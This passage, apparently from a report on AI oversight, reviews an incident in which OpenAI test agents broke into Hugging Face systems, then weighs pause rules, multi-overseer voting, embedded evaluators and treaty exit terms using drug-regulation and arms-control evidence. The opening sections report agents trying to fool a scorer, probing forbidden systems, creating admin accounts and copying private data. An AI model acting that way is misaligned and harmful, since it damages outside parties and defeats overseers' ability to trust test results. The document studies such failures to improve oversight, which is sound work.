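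The investigations differed over what the agents were trying to do. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said they were seeking solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In August OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also described the agents' efforts to get past the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has them and is trying to disguise how it got them. OpenAI's scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

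### Repairs, and what became of the models

Both companies could undo much of the damage to their computers. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding its own systems. But neither company could make copied information secret again. The agents had downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, and one had copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

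The experimental model was easy to withdraw because only a few OpenAI employees used it. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, though it found one more version on 29 July. It encrypted the weights and restricted access to them but did not delete them. Keeping the weights preserves evidence, and it also means OpenAI could use the model again.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol in public use. In preliminary tests after the incident, it found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and software used in its public products. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the public version available, but these safeguards offer no protection in internal tests that omit them.

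Training had selected for some of the misbehaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that contributed to the experimental model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had increased as training went on, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. The cybersecurity test then gave agents a strong reason to look for a way round the rules, because many of its tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

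OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI is also adding more barriers between its tests and the internet, and clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

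Some evidence suggests that the next model improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and ordinary coding tasks may not reproduce the pressure of an impossible task. Another model in Astra's family had also taken part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

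### Critics and official inquiries

Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said OpenAI's report left open which standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the company should decide what follows from it.

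Senate committees and the Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to produce documents, so their inquiries could examine some of what the August reports left out. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role, so it did not start as a response to the incident. California's lawsuit and the European Commission's planned proceedings could also reveal internal documents.

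### How much one case can show

The table gives a judgment on each of the seven features, with the main gap in the two August reports.

| Feature | Result | Reason | Not shown in the August reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in time | Failed | Staff had warnings weeks before the break-in | Why the test continued after 27 June |
| Independence | Partly met | Unpaid outsiders published their own conclusions, but OpenAI limited their scope | Whether outsiders would endorse the remedies |
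| Authority | Partly met | OpenAI could halt everything; no outsider halted anything | Who approved the restart of testing on 7 July |
| Power to leave | Mostly absent | Hugging Face could block the agents only after they had got in | What each affected account holder lost |
| More than one overseer | Mostly met | Two companies' separate evidence identified the source | CrowdStrike's findings in its own words |
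| Reversibility | Partly met | The companies could replace credentials but not recall copied data | Whether anyone else obtained the copied data |
| Selection | Partly met | OpenAI withdrew the main model and changed its training | Independent evidence that the changes work |

A single case can show that a safeguard is not enough. The break-in happened even though OpenAI had alerts, staff who read them and the power to stop the test. The company did stop testing on 5 July, but this achieved little because it resumed without understanding the cause.

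The incident cannot show how much each feature contributed, because several were weak at once. An independent evaluator on site in June might have insisted on a halt, or might have agreed with the on-call staff that the alert was harmless. The incident is also not typical of AI failures. It became public because the victim noticed the attack and published its findings, whereas the Medicare intrusion was discovered only when OpenAI later searched its own records.

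Hindsight also makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose OpenAI's staff receive 500 similar alerts a year and four of them are serious. Pausing testing for half an hour after every alert would take up 250 hours a year, and 496 of the pauses would be unnecessary. The policy would still be worthwhile if ignoring a serious alert did more than 125 times as much harm as one pause, as a break-in at another company almost certainly would. A two-week halt after every alert would be much harder to justify. Developers could replace these invented figures with real ones by publishing how many alerts they receive, how many they dismiss, and how many of the dismissed ones later prove serious.

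## When one criterion works against another

OpenAI's new rule is to pause a test when staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, which speeds up the response but causes some needless pauses. Three other conflicts are as common. Adding overseers can make it harder to reach a decision, the access an evaluator needs can weaken its independence, and an agreement that is easy to leave gives its members little assurance.

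### Speed against care

In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications by a deadline of six months for priority drugs and 12 months (later 10) for most others. If it missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff. That penalty was quick and certain, while any penalty for a careless approval might come years later or not at all.

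*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs it approved under the same system. It reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. These problems were withdrawals or "black-box" warnings, the FDA's most severe kind. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

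Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs. If four of the 13 did not belong there and four in the other group had been overlooked, the rates would be 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The dispute over a few records therefore put the whole result in question.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more years of data and found strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. When the standard deadline moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. The paper also found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times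 the odds of a safety withdrawal.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the second finding. They argued that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. For example, a difficult drug may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline, but it might have caused trouble whenever the agency approved it. After correcting for both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety.

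That explanation is less convincing for deadlines that nobody imposed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge before holidays and at the end of the month and year, with about 20% coming in December, and that drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects. There is no obvious reason for riskier drugs to reach the end of their review just before Christmas, although companies have some influence over when they apply. According to a Cato Institute summary, the researchers propose that an agency either spread its approvals more evenly or put some of those from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before they become final.

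A deadline does less harm if it applies to a temporary step. When OpenAI's 30 minutes run out, the test stops and the investigation continues, whereas the FDA's deadlines put pressure on the final decision. Reviewers can also save time by starting earlier. Chandra, Kao and colleagues studied an FDA programme that gives developers of promising drugs earlier and more frequent contact with agency staff. They found that the programme shortened late-stage development by nearly a quarter, and they found no sign that the drugs were less safe. An AI evaluator who had followed a model through training would have less to learn in the week before its release.

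### How many overseers should it take to order a halt?

Several overseers together catch more faults than one, but only if the rule for acting on their findings allows it. Take again three overseers who each miss 20% of real dangers, and suppose that each also raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. If their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how many of them have to agree:

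| Who must agree to a halt | Real dangers missed | Safe cases halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| A majority | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If all three overseers must agree to stop work, they miss more than twice as many dangers as one overseer acting alone. An organisation can adopt this rule without noticing, by requiring three levels of staff to accept an alert in turn before work stops. The arrangement is popular because it reduces the workload, since the top level would see only ten of every 1,000 safe cases.

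To choose between the rules, let *p* be the share of cases that are dangerous, *M* the cost of missing a danger and *C* the cost of a needless halt. The average cost per case is

*p* × (share of dangers missed) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (share of safe cases halted) × *C*

If one case in 100 is dangerous, letting any one of three overseers order a halt is best when a missed danger is more than about 250 times as bad as a needless halt. Requiring all three to agree is best only when a missed danger is less than about seven times as bad. Between those values, requiring two of the three to agree is best.

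The cost of a needless halt depends mostly on how long it lasts. If a halt costs €1 million a day and takes 90 days to lift, a missed danger would have to cost more than about €22.5 billion to justify letting one overseer act alone. If a review could lift mistaken halts in three days, that threshold would fall to about €750 million.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed the general case of organisations that screen projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, as they define it, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy it goes ahead as soon as any one member approves. For a committee whose members all vote, they show that majority rule is best when members make both kinds of error equally often and an unscreened project would be worth nothing on average. If an unscreened project would have negative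 value on average, and members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, at least a majority should have to approve.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals rises, but by less than the number of new members. So as more evaluators review an AI model, the number of objections needed to halt its release should rise too. Letting any one of three evaluators stop a release may be sensible, but with ten evaluators, each with the same 10% rate of false alarms, at least one would object to 65% of safe models. Sah and Stiglitz assume that members judge independently and share only a yes or a no. If the overseers instead always made the same mistakes, every rule would miss 20% of dangers and halt 10% of safe cases.

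*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes the danger of letting any one party act. In its model, several well-meaning people can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and a typical error is 1, a single person goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, a landowner released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, and they overran much of its farmland.

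The same problem applies to halts when any one member can block something good. But a mistaken release is more serious than a mistaken halt, which an overseer can lift. If four developers could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, the most optimistic one would make a permanent decision for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo, though reversing them still wastes resources and can lead people to repeatedly undo each other's actions.

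Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person demand stronger evidence when others could act too. In one example, the action's true value and people's errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. People could also share their evidence or leave the decision to the group. Bostrom and colleagues call the general idea a principle of conformity.

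A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the philosophers themselves concede that history does not support the principle. Acting alone can be right. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before any other country did, and waiting for consensus would only have kept passengers at risk for longer. The argument for conformity is much stronger when an action can't be undone.

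A two-step rule gets some of the benefits of both approaches. Any one overseer could order a short halt, but only a majority could extend it. Suppose the short halt gives the overseers time to investigate, which halves their error rates to 10% for missed dangers and 5% for false alarms. If the second judgment is independent of the first, they would miss about 3.6% of dangers and impose long halts in only 0.2% of safe cases. Both rates are lower than under simple majority rule, but 27% of safe cases would be halted briefly. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because people who have already objected tend to defend their objection.

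### Keeping inspectors close but impartial

An inspector who works beside a company's staff every day notices things a visitor would miss, but may become reluctant to cause trouble for them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts this risk by keeping resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office on the site and the same access as regular employees, and to keep its staff from warning one another that an inspector is coming. To limit the loyalty that may develop, the NRC generally moves inspectors to another site within seven years. Colleagues from its regional offices also supervise them and carry out their own inspections.

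Inspectors who are at a plant every day can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have found the corrosion. Its inspectors knew of several signs of a leak but did not recognise how serious they were. This looks like a failure of judgment more than of loyalty, so moving inspectors between plants more often might have made it worse.

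Research on auditors suggests that both dangers are real. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, perhaps partly because some of those factories had corrected their faults. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations. In financial auditing, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and found no evidence that they became more common after many years. The first study followed individual auditors and the second followed firms, so a reasonable compromise is to replace the people regularly but keep the same organisation.

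Many of the evaluators now entering AI companies stay for weeks or months, so they are probably in more danger of understanding too little than of growing too loyal. That could change if developers adopt the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend. A team of six could then give each member a one-year term and replace one person every two months. At each change, the other five would have two to ten months' experience.

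Deciding where a departing evaluator should go next is harder. An NRC inspector can move to another company's reactor with little risk to anyone's secrets, but an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would bring knowledge of a competitor's methods. Cooling-off periods would protect those secrets but keep scarce experts away from the work. Charnock and colleagues also suggest supervising evaluators and keeping them apart from unrelated operations, which protects secrets but removes some of the access that makes the arrangement useful. Evaluators could instead return to their own organisation after a term and judge how serious other teams' findings are. The final judgment would then come from someone with no friends at the company, or at least no recent daily contact with them.

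### Agreements that are easy to leave

Collingridge's advice to keep options open is good for a society making its own decisions about a technology, but in an agreement between rivals, each party's freedom to change its mind is a risk to the others.

Suppose two AI developers agree to stop training more capable models, and either would need two months to get ready to restart. If one prepares in advance, leaves the agreement openly and resumes work at once, it gains a two-month lead. If it must give two months' notice, the other can get ready in the meantime and the lead disappears. A developer that resumes in secret gains the time until someone detects it plus the two months its rival needs to restart. If detection also takes two months, the lead is four months, and a capability that doubles every four months would double in that time.

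A notice period on its own therefore rewards cheating over honest withdrawal, so the agreement also needs verification. If inspectors visit every month and each visit has a 50% chance of revealing secret training, the chance of it staying hidden through six visits is about 1.6%. But even instant detection would leave the cheater with a two-month lead, so the agreement must also penalize cheating, for example by cutting off access to new chips.

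Arms control offers some evidence. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, which Russia denied. According to American intelligence, the work probably began by the mid-2000s, after the inspections had ended. Inspectors might not have found the missile anyway, because they visited only certain declared sites.

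The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice in February 2019, left on 2 August, and 16 days later tested a missile the treaty had banned. The notice period gave both governments time to negotiate, but it did not stop either from preparing for the treaty's end.

Abolishing the right to leave would not solve the problem. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that an exit clause works like insurance, encouraging states to join and to accept deeper commitments than they otherwise would. A pause in AI development might also turn out to be a mistake, and a long notice period would then prolong it. It makes sense to set the notice period at roughly the time the other parties need to respond, and to continue inspections until it ends. The party that leaves should also have to give its reasons, because the others would want to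 see any evidence it has found that the pause is unnecessary.

Current voluntary commitments have few of these protections. Anthropic could drop its earlier promise to pause by publishing a new policy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace. These evaluators would share a weakness with the missile inspectors, because they could see inside a participating company but might miss a training run at an undeclared data centre.

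### The cost of delay

Critics of strict regulation argue that oversight itself causes deaths. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, warns that strict approval standards can deprive patients of helpful treatments now and reduce the number of new drugs in future. These losses are easy to overlook because patients who die waiting for a drug are less visible than those injured by an approved one.

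The economist Sam Peltzman gave an early estimate of these losses in 1973. After a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, the number of new drugs in the United States fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He concluded that patients lost more by missing out on good drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. His critics answered that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries.

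Stronger evidence comes from the FDA's deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approvals under the 1992 law brought benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years, even if the law caused every safety withdrawal of a drug submitted under it. On these figures, faster approval did more good than harm, even if Carpenter was right that rushed decisions were less safe. But the benefit estimate is indirect, because it converts the economic value of earlier access into years of life rather than counting patients who survived.

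The best reply is that the 1992 law paid for more oversight. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, and the FDA used the fees to hire more reviewers. Its drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Much of the delay critics complain about may therefore come from having too few reviewers rather than from the review itself. The drawback is that by 2008 companies' fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, and the industry had helped to negotiate the deadlines.

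Delay has also saved people. In 1960 a company wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, began asking it for more evidence that the drug was safe. She was still refusing approval a year later, when doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

Delaying a new AI model deprives people of its improvement over the one they already have. Suppose a new medical model would save 1,000 more lives a month than its predecessor. During a two-month review, 2,000 people would die whom the new model would have saved. If the review had a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, the disaster would have to kill more than 2 million people for the review to save lives on average. That is a strong argument against long reviews for most medical software, but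 a much weaker one for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic. It is weaker still if evaluators who had followed the model's training needed only one extra week, which would lower the threshold to about 230,000 deaths.
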